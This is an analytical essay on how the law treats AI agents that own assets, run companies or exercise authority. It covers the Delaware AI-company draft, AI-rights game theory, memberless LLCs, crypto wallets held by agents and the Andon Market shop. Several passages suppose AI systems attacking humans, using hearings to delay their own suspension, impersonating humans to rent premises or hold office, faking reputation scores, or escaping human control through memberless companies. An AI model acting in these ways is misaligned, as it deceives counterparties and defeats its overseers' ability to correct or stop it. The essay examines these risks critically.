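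Applicants must also swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate the AI agent when the test ends, or earlier if officials suspend it. Unlike the member's right to replace the manager, this condition concerns physical control. A right to dismiss the agent would be of little use if the agent kept running on computers the member couldn't reach.

The trial would last 30 months. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it, which leaves up to six months to set up the trial.

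Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez defend the plan by arguing that AI agents will do business anyway, and that a registered company with capital gives injured people someone to sue. The argument has some force, especially since Nay thinks existing law in several states may already let an AI agent run a company alone. But both have an interest in the plan. Nay's company leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State and would chair the committee. Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees, and she has said that a new type of company would hugely benefit the state's finances.

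### Counting AI systems

Lawyers who want to hold an AI agent responsible need to identify it. This can be difficult because one "agent" may consist of many copies of several models, which can split, merge or disappear between a bad decision and the lawsuit about it. To address this problem, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, in *How to Count AIs* (2026). AI systems would run this legal entity, which could own property, make contracts and go to court.

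An A-corp would connect what an AI system does to human owners whom a court can find, and would give the AI systems inside it a shared pool of assets to lose. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect that systems controlling such a pool would have reason to keep out others whose goals might lead them to waste it. The systems would then sort themselves into units, so the law would not have to decide in advance which copies make up one agent.

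The first job is plausible and resembles what a company already does for its human staff. A customer with a faulty machine can sue the factory's owner without knowing which worker tightened the bolt. The second job depends on the AI systems caring what happens to the assets. One way to check this before relying on it would be to test whether a harsher penalty changes an agent's behaviour, as Anagnou and Salge suggest.

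### Whether property rights would make peace pay

A stronger proposal would let AI systems own things themselves. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers the prospect of human-level AI systems that pursue goals people don't want. It argues that existing law makes violent conflict with such systems more likely, because an AI system without rights has nothing to gain from leaving people alone. People can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, and it can expect them to.

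They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. The numbers below are illustrative, with the humans' payoff listed first.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system doesn't attack, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI system faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

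Salib and Goldstein would change the game by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades over a long period, with courts to enforce them. Suppose these trades are worth an extra 5 to each side, but only if neither attacks. Peace is then worth 8 to each side, which is more than the 4 from a surprise attack.

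Attacking is still better against an opponent who attacks, since it gives 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable without guaranteeing it. If p is the chance that the other side is peaceful, peace gives an expected 8p and attack gives an expected 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Peace is better when p is above 0.2. The humans and the AI system are in much the same position as the factory's staff with their new director, where either general obedience or general refusal could last.

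The outcome then depends on the payoffs. If an AI system became so strong that a successful attack was worth 10 to it, trade worth 5 would no longer be enough to deter it. Salib and Goldstein reply to a related worry with the economic principle of comparative advantage. Even an AI system that is better than people at every task has limited time and computing power, so it can gain by paying people to do the tasks at which its advantage is smallest. This is correct, but it shows only that an AI system can gain more by trading than by not trading, not that it would gain more by buying the factory from people than by taking it.

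Owning property could also give an AI system more to gain from attacking. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* mentions the worry that personhood would let AI systems legally accumulate resources and concentrate power. After ten years of peaceful trade, an AI system might own power plants and computers that it didn't have at the start, which would make a war easier for it to win even though the trade had also made peace more valuable.

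The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems also depend on humans continuing to uphold them. An AI system has reason to value its property only if it expects courts to keep protecting it. Legislatures can change property law, and an AI system with only these rights could not vote against such a change, as a human owner can. The proposal therefore works best if people would lose a lot by taking the rights back, but in that case a mistake in granting them would also do the most damage.

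The Delaware draft would test almost none of this. Its AI agents would own nothing and could expect to be terminated within about two years, so an agent that cared about its future would have little to gain from the factory's success.

### Cheap copies and thin capital

Fines and lawsuits also do little to deter a company with little money. Suppose an AI-run company can save $2 million by skipping safety checks, but doing so creates a 10% chance of $50 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would do the checks. But if the company pays the $2 million out to its owner as profit and keeps only $1 million in capital, it can lose no more than that $1 million. Its expected loss is then $100,000, far less than the $2 million saved.

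Human owners have used thinly funded companies in this way for a long time. AI managers make it easier because they are easy to copy. One owner could set up 20 such companies, each run by a copy of the same AI manager. If all 20 skipped the checks, on average two would cause an accident and go bankrupt. The other 18 would carry on, and the owner could set up two replacements under the same manager within an afternoon. A human manager who had bankrupted two companies would have trouble finding a third to run. An AI system's record doesn't follow a copy with a new name unless someone keeps a register.

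The Delaware capital rules deal with part of this by counting likely future claims as liabilities and forbidding an AIC to pay out profits if that would leave it with too little to cover them. The rules would work only if someone estimated the risk before the accident, and an owner who had skipped the safety checks would have an incentive to estimate it low. An organisation must apply separately for each business idea it tests, but the draft does not limit the number of applications. That is probably safe while a committee examines each one. The missing limit would matter more if Delaware later opened this kind of company to anyone who paid the fee, as it does with ordinary companies.

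### The case against any rights

In *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), Hoel and Aguirre argue that AI systems should have almost no rights. They distinguish natural personhood, which human beings have because of what they are, from juristic personhood, which companies have because it is useful. Natural personhood, in their view, requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good and bad things. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, because of how engineers build them. They argue that even a conscious system would lack the kind of consciousness natural personhood requires, partly because the most advanced systems increasingly work as swarms rather than as individuals.

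That argument doesn't apply to the factory, because nobody thinks a company has to feel anything to own land. Their case against juristic personhood is more relevant. They think granting AI systems almost any right, including by creating companies run only by machines, would start a slide toward a "rights monster" that leaves human beings without power. They say the Delaware proposal would give an AI agent a corporation's rights "in practice".

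This is inaccurate as a description of the law, since the rights would belong to the AIC and the member could dismiss or retrain the agent. It might still correctly predict what happens in practice, because a member who never looked at the records would leave the agent in charge of nearly everything the company owned.

*Should AIs be people too*, from the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Aguirre, distinguishes "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from "thick" personhood, which includes voting and free speech. The evidence that thin personhood leads to thick is mixed. Rivers and idols have had thin personhood for years without gaining the right to vote. But American companies began with property and contracts and have since won constitutional protection for political spending, most famously in the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision. An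 AI-run company might get that protection without any new law, because it is a company. Machine-run companies are therefore a more serious worry than AI systems owning things in their own names, which would require legislators or judges to do something new and conspicuous.

Some opponents of AI rights also fear that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer that American law already balances one party's rights against other people's safety. They argue that even an AI system with a right to continued existence could be subject to a compulsory off-switch, as long as the suspension was reversible and saved the system's state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. The argument is convincing about what courts could allow but less reassuring about speed, because a system with the right to a hearing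 might use it to delay its suspension. That risk would depend largely on whether the hearing came before or after the suspension.

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control over AI systems, that governments register the systems, and that courts be able to read a record of the systems' decisions. The Delaware draft partly follows these recommendations by requiring the AIC to register, the agent to document what it does, and the member to be able to terminate it. But the member can be a company, and the draft doesn't require a human to read the agent's records while the business is running.

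## What an AI system can hold without being recognised as the holder

An AI system that the law bars from owning a factory could still have the code to its gate. People often control things that belong to someone else, and judges decided such cases long before computers existed.

### Title, possession and use

In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The court held that the boy had a better right to the jewel than anyone except its true owner, so the goldsmith had to pay him for it. Possession is weaker than title, but it gives the possessor rights against most other people.

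To possess a thing in law, a person has to control it and intend to hold it for herself. A factory worker who picks up the company's drill holds it on the company's behalf, so the company has both title and possession, and the worker has only the ability to use the drill.

An AI system with the gate code and the machine passwords can do what the worker can do, and often more. But without legal personhood, it can't have a possessor's rights. If a thief took the drills, the system couldn't sue him as the boy sued the goldsmith. In England, someone who has occupied registered land without permission for ten years can apply to become its owner, although the existing owner can usually defeat the application by objecting. An AI system that had run the factory for ten years against the owner's wishes couldn't apply.

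### A rule that doesn't ask who is signing

An AI system with a stolen bank password can move money only because the bank mistakes its orders for the account holder's. Transfers of Bitcoin and similar cryptocurrencies don't depend on such a mistake.

A cryptocurrency is a shared record of how many coins are at each address, and many computers keep copies of it. Each address has a matching private key, a secret number used to sign transfers of its coins. The computers record a transfer if the signature matches the address and the coins are there, without checking who or what signed it.

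In Hindriks's terms, the base rule for spending a coin is that the spender must have its key, and an AI system with the key meets that rule just as a banker would. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) makes this a central argument for building an economy of AI agents on such ledgers. Banks ask for a passport or a company registration, which an agent doesn't have, but anyone or anything that can generate a key can start trading.

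This gives the AI system a power, in Hohfeld's sense, to change who can spend the coins, but no claim to keep them. If someone copies the key and moves the coins, the computers record the transfer like any other. Copying is a serious risk because a key is only information. Irwin Mitchell's *Coinkite Coldcard exploit* explains that anyone who gets a wallet's recovery phrase, a list of words that encodes its keys, can normally recreate the wallet and control its contents.

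The law has its own rules about who owns a coin, and claims against thieves depend on those rules. In 2019 an English insurer paid hackers about $950,000 in bitcoin to unlock a client's computers, then traced most of the coins to an exchange. A judge treated bitcoin as property and granted an order to stop anyone from moving them. The hackers had met the ledger's rule by having the key, but the insurer had the better legal claim. An AI system can likewise meet the ledger's rule without having a claim that a court would uphold.

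### Who had the keys

The bot Truth Terminal, the best-known "AI millionaire", helped to make its money through its posts, but it did not have its own keys. Its creator, the performance artist and researcher Andy Ayrey, controlled the money. Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, reports that the bot earned millions in cryptocurrency and gained a following among technology billionaires. In October 2024 the head of the exchange Coinbase offered to set up a wallet for the bot because, as CryptoSlate reported, Ayrey managed its existing one. The bot replied that it had no autonomy because it had no wallet. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* adds that the bot could only write text, not trade, and that Ayrey promised to move the wallet to a trust or something similar.

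An agent called Lobstar Wilde had much more control. Its creator, Nik Pash, worked at OpenAI and gave it a cryptocurrency wallet on February 20, 2026, according to ForkLog (2026). The agent posted on X and sent small amounts to people who asked. Two days later, a user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, for treatment. SolanaFloor's *AI agent accidentally gifts entire 441K memecoin holdings* puts the intended gift at $300 to $320. The agent instead sent the user all its LOBSTAR tokens, about 5% of the total supply. Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, says he had started a new session after an error and the agent had forgotten everything from the previous one.

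The agent could sign transfers without asking Pash, so it did control the wallet. But Pash had supplied the wallet and could restart the software that used it. If he had kept the recovery phrase, he could also have emptied the wallet himself. Ownership of the tokens is less clear, since other people had sent them to the agent's wallet. An AI system can't own a gift, so the tokens presumably belonged to Pash. Any legal claim to get them back would then have been his too, and the agent could only post about its mistake, which it did.

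Wallets can divide control more explicitly. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a wallet with one key for the human owner and another for the agent. The agent can spend everything in the wallet until the owner cancels its key, much as Luna can spend on a company card until Andon Labs cancels it. In Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free*, the developers sealed an agent's keys and the password to its X account inside secure hardware, so that only the agent could use them. They call this exclusive ownership, but exclusive control would be more accurate. Whoever has the hardware can presumably still unplug it, though they couldn't then spend the coins either.

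### What the coins will buy

An AI system with a key can hold coins without anyone recognising it as the holder, but the coins have value only if people accept them. Lobstar Wilde wrote that it had given away a quarter of a million dollars, while HodlFM (2026) valued the tokens at $441,788. Nobody can know what 5% of a joke currency is worth until someone tries to sell it, because the price depends on how many people still want to buy.

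For some coins, it also needs the issuer's cooperation. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest coins tied to the dollar, can freeze the coins at any address. In August 2022 Circle froze about $75,000 of its coins at addresses that the US government had just sanctioned. The holders could still sign transfers with their keys, but the transfers no longer went through. Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, but an exchange can refuse to turn bitcoin into euros for a customer without identity papers, and the factory's electricity supplier can refuse to accept bitcoin as payment.

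Xu hopes that agents can avoid most of this by dealing with one another. An agent would sell its services for coins and spend the coins on computing time and energy, with no human to open an account or sign a contract. Smart contracts, which are programs on the ledger that release a payment when some condition is met, would replace courts. This could work well for a computing task whose result a program can check. It would work less well for ten tonnes of steel, because the program can't verify that the steel arrived or was the right grade, so someone has to report that and the other party has to trust the report.

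The people who own the computers and power plants would also have to keep taking the coins. So a cryptocurrency key gives an AI system some institutional power in its own right, because the system meets a rule that the coin's users accept. This power is narrow, since the system can pay anyone willing to take the coins but can't use them to put the factory site in its own name.

### When people take an AI system for a human

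In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that people and organisations can no longer assume there is a human on the other side of an interaction. Some payment companies deal with this by identifying the agent. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase, and the cardholder still pays.

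Without such a label, the effect of a mistake depends on what the mistake is about. Suppose a steel merchant agrees a price by email with the factory's purchasing manager, and later learns that the manager is an AI system. If the company had put the system in charge of purchasing, the contract should stand, because the merchant was dealing with the company all along. The laws of most American states allow a program to make a contract for the person or company using it, even if no human reviews the terms.

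Suppose an AI system rents a warehouse for itself under an invented human name. The landlord and the neighbours believe he has a tenant. If only a legal person can be a tenant, they are wrong, just as a shopkeeper is wrong to think a counterfeit note is money. The system still has a working door code and a landlord who leaves it alone, which may be all it needs for months. But if he changes the lock, it has no lease to rely on.

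A human impostor can get more than this. In the English case of *Lewis v Averay* (1971), a man posing as the actor Richard Greene bought a car with a worthless cheque and sold it to a student named Averay. The Court of Appeal held that the original owner had meant to sell to the man in front of him, whatever his name was, so the sale was valid until the owner cancelled it. Averay had bought the car honestly before then and could keep it. In *Shogun Finance v Hudson* (2003), by contrast, a crook got a car by using another man's name and driving licence in a written credit agreement. The House of Lords decided by three to two that the finance company had agreed to deal only with the man named in the document, so the crook never had a valid contract, and the person who honestly bought the car from him lost it.

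If the man who fooled the seller in *Lewis v Averay* had been an AI system negotiating by video, nobody would have been there to take ownership of the car, so the system would have had no ownership to pass on to Averay. Averay would have lost the car because of a fact he had no way of knowing. A judge would have good reason to look for a human or a company behind the system and treat that party as the buyer.

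Informal authority works differently because it may have no rule about who qualifies. Suppose the factory's staff organise their shifts through a coordinator they know only from text messages. Nobody appointed the coordinator, but everyone has got into the habit of doing what it suggests. After six months they learn that it is an AI system, and they stop. Until then, it really had authority, of the same kind that Sally had among her friends.

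One could object that the staff's acceptance always carried an unspoken condition that the coordinator be human, which the AI system never met. How they now judge a worker who ignored the schedule in March would be some evidence. If they still think she let her colleagues down, they probably had no such condition, but they probably did if they think she had no obligation because the schedule came from a machine.

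### Officials with invalid appointments

Sometimes an official serves for years before anyone discovers that the appointment was invalid. If everything the official did were then void, couples might turn out to be unmarried and buyers might lose their homes. To avoid this, English and American judges uphold the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office, at least where members of the public relied on those acts. This is called the de facto officer doctrine.

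The de facto officer doctrine applies only if the office itself legally exists. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court refused to uphold railway bonds issued by the commissioners of a Tennessee county because the law creating their board was unconstitutional. The doctrine also may not protect an official's acts from someone who objects in time. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the same court ordered a new hearing for a member of the Coast Guard who had challenged the appointment of two of his appeal judges while his case was still before them.

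English courts also consider what the official knew. In *Coppard v Customs and Excise* (2003), a judge had sat in the High Court without authority, but the Court of Appeal upheld his decision because he and everyone else had believed he was authorised. The court said the doctrine would not help a person who knew he was not a judge. British company law has a similar rule for directors with defective appointments. In *Morris v Kanssen* (1946), the House of Lords held that an earlier version of that rule did not protect the acts of someone who had never been validly appointed.

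Suppose a county appoints an AI system as its land registrar, believing it to be human, and the system records 500 sales before anyone finds out. The office exists, someone made an appointment, and the buyers acted honestly, which all favour upholding the sales. However, a judge might decide that appointing software doesn't count as an appointment. An English judge would also ask whether the system knew that it couldn't hold the post, and would almost certainly conclude that it did if they presumed as much about an agent's knowledge as the Delaware draft does.

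The better result would be to uphold the sales anyway, because the doctrine exists mainly to protect people like the 500 buyers, who had the same reason to trust the register whether a human or a machine kept it. A court could do this without deciding that the AI system had ever been the registrar. Under the traditional American rule, an invalidly appointed official can't even claim the salary. The 500 changes of ownership would therefore stand, but the system would have no right to make any more.

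### Power from being judged against an ideal

The landlord and the county at least thought that someone held a status. The philosopher Åsa Burman has identified a kind of power that works through ideals instead of rights and duties. She calls it telic power. An agent has telic power in an area of life if other people can measure it against an ideal, and how close they think it comes affects what it can achieve there.

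Guli’ and Moretti (2025), in *Critique of telic power*, repeat Burman's example of Sweden's Medical Research Council, where about three decades ago a woman applying for a research fellowship had to be 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same competence score. No rule gave men extra points. Burman attributes the gap to the council members' shared ideal of the researcher as male. Telic power can vary between settings. Burman imagines a physicist named Quentin whose muscles help him get elected to the board of his gym but count against him when his department chooses a chair.

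An AI system could clearly have telic power. If the factory's engineers came to see one system as an excellent judge of why machines fail, they would consult it first and act on its answers. An equally accurate system that seemed glib to them would influence them less, even though neither system had an official position.

Guli’ and Moretti like the concept but doubt Burman has shown that telic power can exist without deontic power. In her main examples, being close to an ideal matters because it helps someone get a fellowship, a post or custody of a child, all of which involve rights. They also argue that informal roles carry entitlements of their own. Celebrities expect the best room in the hotel, and people often think they should have it. An uncool person lacks such entitlements, and is likely to hear "says who?" after announcing that everyone will wear pink on Wednesdays. The engineers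 might similarly start to think that the AI system was owed a hearing, and blame a colleague who stripped down a motor without asking it. On this view, the system would then have an informal status as well as a good reputation.

This could easily happen, but it doesn't seem inevitable. The engineers could keep consulting the system only because its answers were good, and stop when they found a better system, without anyone thinking they had wronged it. A celebrity's irritation at getting a small room is also weak evidence that she had a right to a bigger one.

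Guli’ and Moretti are more convincing when they argue that telic power affects people who reject the ideal. Many of the women who applied to the council presumably did not think a researcher should be a man, but they still got the lower scores. Coming close to an ideal also doesn't always help. University staff may see students with dyslexia as far from the ideal student, and give them extra time in exams for that reason.

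### Sorting and steering people without their acceptance

Kőszeghy (2024), in *Mindless Scrolls*, argues that some social categories and forms of power don't depend on collective acceptance. His main example is an advertising category that Google calls "Married". It contains people who have told Google that they are married, along with others whose online behaviour looks similar. Google sometimes put Kőszeghy in it, although he was not married. A person can belong to Google's category just by having produced the right data, even without knowing that the category exists, whereas being married requires other people to accept rules about marriage.

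Even the engineers may not understand the categories their system produces. A journalist studying Netflix's film genres found that two actors from the 1950s television series *Perry Mason* ranked above Meryl Streep and Samuel L. Jackson, and the engineer in charge could not explain why. In another case, researchers used a program to sort more than ten thousand Twitter users into 20 groups by the words they used, without specifying the groups in advance.

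Kőszeghy makes a similar argument about nudging, which means steering people by making some choices easier without penalising the others. A cafeteria nudges people by putting the salads at the front, and a video service does it by filling the screen with films it predicts someone will watch. He contrasts nudges with a score for good teaching, which can affect a professor's career in secret but has more effect if professors know about it and try to raise it. A nudge doesn't need this kind of cooperation. He takes no position on whether the algorithm itself or only the people behind it hold the power. Under Lazar's test, the power could sometimes belong to the algorithm.

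Kőszeghy is right that a program can sort and steer people who accept nothing about it. But he uses "status" more broadly than Searle does, to mean any constraint or opportunity that exists only because something represents it. Someone in Google's "Married" category sees different advertisements but gains no rights or duties from it. A tax program might well keep putting people in the correct bracket in a world without minds, as Kőszeghy remarks, but nobody in that world would owe any tax.

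Many of the harsher effects he has in mind also depend on ordinary institutions. When a program classes a loan applicant as a bad risk, the bank can turn her down because it has the right to decide whom it lends to. Her refusal doesn't depend on her accepting the program's category, but it does require people to accept the bank's rights over its money.

In *Nonideal Social Ontology*, a review of Burman's book of that name, Thomasson distinguishes entitlements, such as a right to vote, from abilities, such as being likely to get a job. Burman's theory covers four kinds of social power: deontic power, telic power, the further advantages that come with having a status, and the effects of a person's place in a social structure, such as an economic class. Thomasson objects that the word "power" here covers both entitlements and abilities. Controlling a nudge or having a good reputation gives the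 holder an ability to affect what people do, but not an entitlement.

### Scoring the factory's staff

Suppose an AI system gives each of a factory's 100 workers a score from 0 to 100, based on data from the machines. The kind of power this gives the system depends on how the factory uses the scores.

| Use of the score | What a high scorer gains | What happens if people stop accepting that the score should count |
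|---|---|---|
| The pay agreement promises a bonus to anyone who scores 80 or more | A claim to the bonus | The parties can remove the bonus from the agreement |
| Supervisors believe that high scorers are good workers | A better chance of promotion | Supervisors stop relying on the score |
| A scheduling app secretly shows high scorers the best shifts first | An easier choice of good shifts | The app works as before until someone changes it |

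The bonus involves institutional power. When the system changes a worker's score from 79 to 80, it gives her a claim to the bonus, because the company and the staff have agreed that its scores count. She has the claim even if her supervisor thinks the score is nonsense. The AI system doesn't have to be a party to the agreement, just as a football referee doesn't have to be a member of either club.

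When supervisors use the AI system's score to judge who is a good worker, the workers they think well of have the telic power. The system affects which workers have it by influencing the supervisors, who then use their own authority to promote people. If the supervisors also judged the system to be an excellent assessor, it would have telic power of its own, but it still could not promote anyone.

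The scheduling app also gives the AI system only influence, though possibly a lot of it. If 70 of the 100 workers take whatever shift the app shows them first, the system largely determines where they will be on Saturday. The other 30 can choose another shift without disobeying anyone.

AI agents may soon depend on scores of this kind too. Reid and colleagues describe Project NANDA at MIT, which is building a shared registry that gives agents reputation signals for qualities such as accuracy and punctuality. An agent with a good reputation could win work from strangers without owning anything or holding any office. But the signals come from agents' reports about one another, so a group of agents could inflate one another's scores, or a single agent could pose as many different satisfied customers.

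## Companies and people as fronts

A good reputation can get an AI system work, but the system still needs a front to sign a lease. The front can be a company that the system runs or a person who lets the system use her name. The landlord, the bank and the land registry then have to accept only the front, and they already know how to deal with companies and people.

### A company with no members

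The owners of an American limited liability company (LLC), called members, run it under an operating agreement that they can write much as they like. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that such an agreement can commit the company to do whatever a program decides. He supports this in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) by noting that some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that only software calculates, and that the results are enforceable if the agreement makes them so.

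Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how the software could end up in sole charge:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement under which it acts as a certain program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and its computers to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

If the factory's founder did this, the LLC would own the site, the machines and the AI system that ran it. The system would own nothing, but no member could overrule it, retrain it or close the business. Bayern calls this "a very close surrogate for legal personhood". The company would still be subject to the rest of the law. Regulators could act against it, and if someone sued it and the system failed to hire a lawyer, the company would probably lose by default.

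The fourth step is the controversial one. Under a model law that more than twenty states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without a member. Bayern argues that this is only a default, which the operating agreement can change or remove. The period in New York's statute is 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement".

### Whether courts would allow it

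The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks they would not. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he relies partly on New York's definition of an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", which he reads to mean that a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. He also thinks the statute's use of "him or her" for a manager suggests that the legislators had human beings in mind.

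Bayern answers that definitions don't override a statute's working rules. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute deals with LLCs that have no members. He is also right that the pronouns prove very little, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

But the section Bayern relies on gives the last member's legal representative time to step in and continue the company. That is much narrower than letting a company continue without members indefinitely, and a judge who disliked that result could reasonably hold that a "period" has to end. German lawyers have argued about memberless companies since 1915, because a German company can lose its only member by accident, for example by inheriting its own shares from him. Bayern, Burri and colleagues report in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that most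 of these lawyers would let such a company exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of their reasons is that the company has nobody to make its decisions, but that objection is weaker if an AI system can make them.

Bayern's second version avoids the problem by having the founder set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, finds Bayern's reading of the rules on memberless companies questionable, but thinks the second version is probably possible in all or nearly all American states. One state would be enough, because the others generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. No court seems to have ruled on either version, so these are predictions about what judges would do.

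Bayern's most convincing argument works even if the company keeps its members. He asks how an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands who can act only if they all agree. In the second company, every member could be human and still have no practical way to overrule the software. A rule that every company must have a member would therefore not guarantee that a human controls it.

John Nay, an advocate of the Delaware draft, and the legal scholar Daniel Gervais argued in *Science* in 2023 that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI system from running a company by itself. They would rather use this possibility than close it. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon*, they think placing AI agents inside legal entities makes it easier to track what the agents do and prevent harm. They would also train agents to follow the letter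 and spirit of the law, and use other AI models to monitor them. The tracking argument is good for a company with known owners. An injured worker could also sue a memberless company, but she would have nobody to question about why the safety guard was off.

Some states have deliberately written their company law to accommodate software. Vermont lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that cryptocurrencies use. Reyes (2021) discusses several states' laws that allow businesses run entirely by code.

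### Why LoPucki is alarmed

LoPucki calls a company an algorithmic entity if an algorithm makes its decisions without human participation. He thinks such companies would make AI much more dangerous. A program that extorted ransoms in bitcoin could keep the coins, but it couldn't use them to lease a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It might invent a human identity, but it would always risk discovery. But a company is a real legal person. Business people are used to different employees speaking for a company, so they wouldn't find it odd that the program never appeared in person.

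Bayern replies that the program could get nearly all of this from one willing human collaborator, so a company without humans adds little. LoPucki disagrees because almost any human collaborator would refuse to commit some cruelties, and the police can threaten her with prison. Unlike a program, she also can't copy herself. These are real differences, but the first assumes that an AI system would be more willing to be cruel than its collaborator, though present systems sometimes refuse requests that a person is happy to make.

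LoPucki argues that bans would fail because a company of this kind could put copies of itself in many jurisdictions. He supposes that ten jurisdictions are each 90% likely to pass a ban, and says that a company with a copy in each would expect one copy to survive. One is the average, but even if the ten decide independently, there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that they all pass the ban. Legislators also copy one another, as the nearly identical state bills against AI personhood show, which makes a complete ban even more likely. The argument still has some force because the states that sell the most company charters have a financial reason to hold out.

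### The rule that directors be human

Corporations, the form that most large American companies take, seem better protected than LLCs, because Delaware's statute requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person (a human being). *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* reads current law as firmly requiring human managers for corporations while letting any legal person manage other kinds of firm. The article recommends keeping this distinction and allowing AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, since corporations can do more damage.

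LoPucki thinks the line is much less firm. The rule about directors applies to members of a board, and another part of the Delaware statute lets a corporation's founding certificate set up another kind of management. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate states that it has no board and that an LLC manages it. Delaware issued the charter, but that is weak evidence about the law, because an official who accepts a document for filing hasn't decided that everything in it is valid. A judge might still hold that a human being has to be in charge somewhere along the chain.

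Other countries leave less room for this. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and the managing director of a German limited company must be human. German owners who knowingly leave the management to a person who may not be a director are also liable to the company for the damage that person causes. (A court would have to decide whether an AI system counts as a "person" for this purpose, so owners might escape liability precisely because the system has no legal personhood.)

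A strict rule guarantees that a human holds the office. She might sign whatever an AI system puts in front of her, but she can also refuse, and a court can disqualify her or make her pay. The staff of a memberless LLC would have no such person to appeal to.

### When an agent's act binds a company

Courts need rules about whose acts count as a company's own. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of another party, the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard American definition, under which both sides agree to the relationship, the principal keeps a right of control, and the agent can change the principal's legal position.

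An agent has actual authority to take an action if the principal's words or conduct give it good reason to think the principal wants it to take that action. It has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct give an outsider good reason to think the agent is authorised. Suppose the factory's company lets its purchasing manager spend up to €50,000 on an order of steel, and she orders €80,000 worth. She had no actual authority to place that order. Whether the company has to pay depends on other facts, such as whether it gave the supplier good reason to think she was authorised.

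| What happened | Does the company have to pay? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The company had told the merchant about the limit | No | The merchant had no good reason to believe she could exceed it |
| The company had paid for several earlier orders above the limit without complaint | Probably | The company's own conduct misled the merchant |
| The company had never dealt with the merchant, and only the manager's own word suggested that she could place orders | Probably not | An agent can't create authority just by claiming it |
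| The company found out about the order and chose to keep the steel | Yes | The company approved the purchase afterwards |

These rules fit AI systems imperfectly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law to analyse them, but an AI system apparently can't be an agent in the traditional legal sense, because the law requires both parties to be persons. Judges can reach similar results by treating the system as a tool of the company that uses it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that the American rules on automated contracts already work without recognising the machine as a person.

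Treating the AI as a tool may be worse for the company. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. Strictly, it ruled on a careless misstatement rather than a contract, but a company that blames its own software can expect little sympathy. Some companies accept the software's mistakes as their own. Desai and Riedl mention the head of a company valued at $1.8 billion who used AI tools to build the business, and who honoured the wrong prices that the software quoted to customers.

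An AI system's power to buy steel for the factory therefore comes from the company, and the directors can withdraw it by telling the merchant that the system no longer speaks for them. The memberless LLC is unusual because the system's authority comes from an operating agreement that nobody is left to change.

### Andon Market

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that the AI system Luna has run since April 2026, is the best-known working example of a company that carries out an AI system's decisions. Its website calls it "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and has a motto signed by "Luna, Owner". Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive.

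Luna is neither in law. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs signed the lease, while Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that the two founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed it, presumably on the company's behalf. Either way, the landlord has a tenant he can sue. The corporate card mentioned in Trend Hunter's *Andon Labs Launches the AI-Led Andon Market* (2026) presumably belongs to an account in Andon Labs' name, so the bank would seek any unpaid balance from the startup.

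KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna placed some large and unnecessary orders in its first weeks. Andon Labs could hardly expect a candle supplier to take back stock just because Luna isn't a person. The company publicly announced that it had given Luna the job of buying stock, so the supplier would have a very strong case that the orders bind the company. Calling Luna the owner slightly strengthens that case but gives Luna no power of its own.

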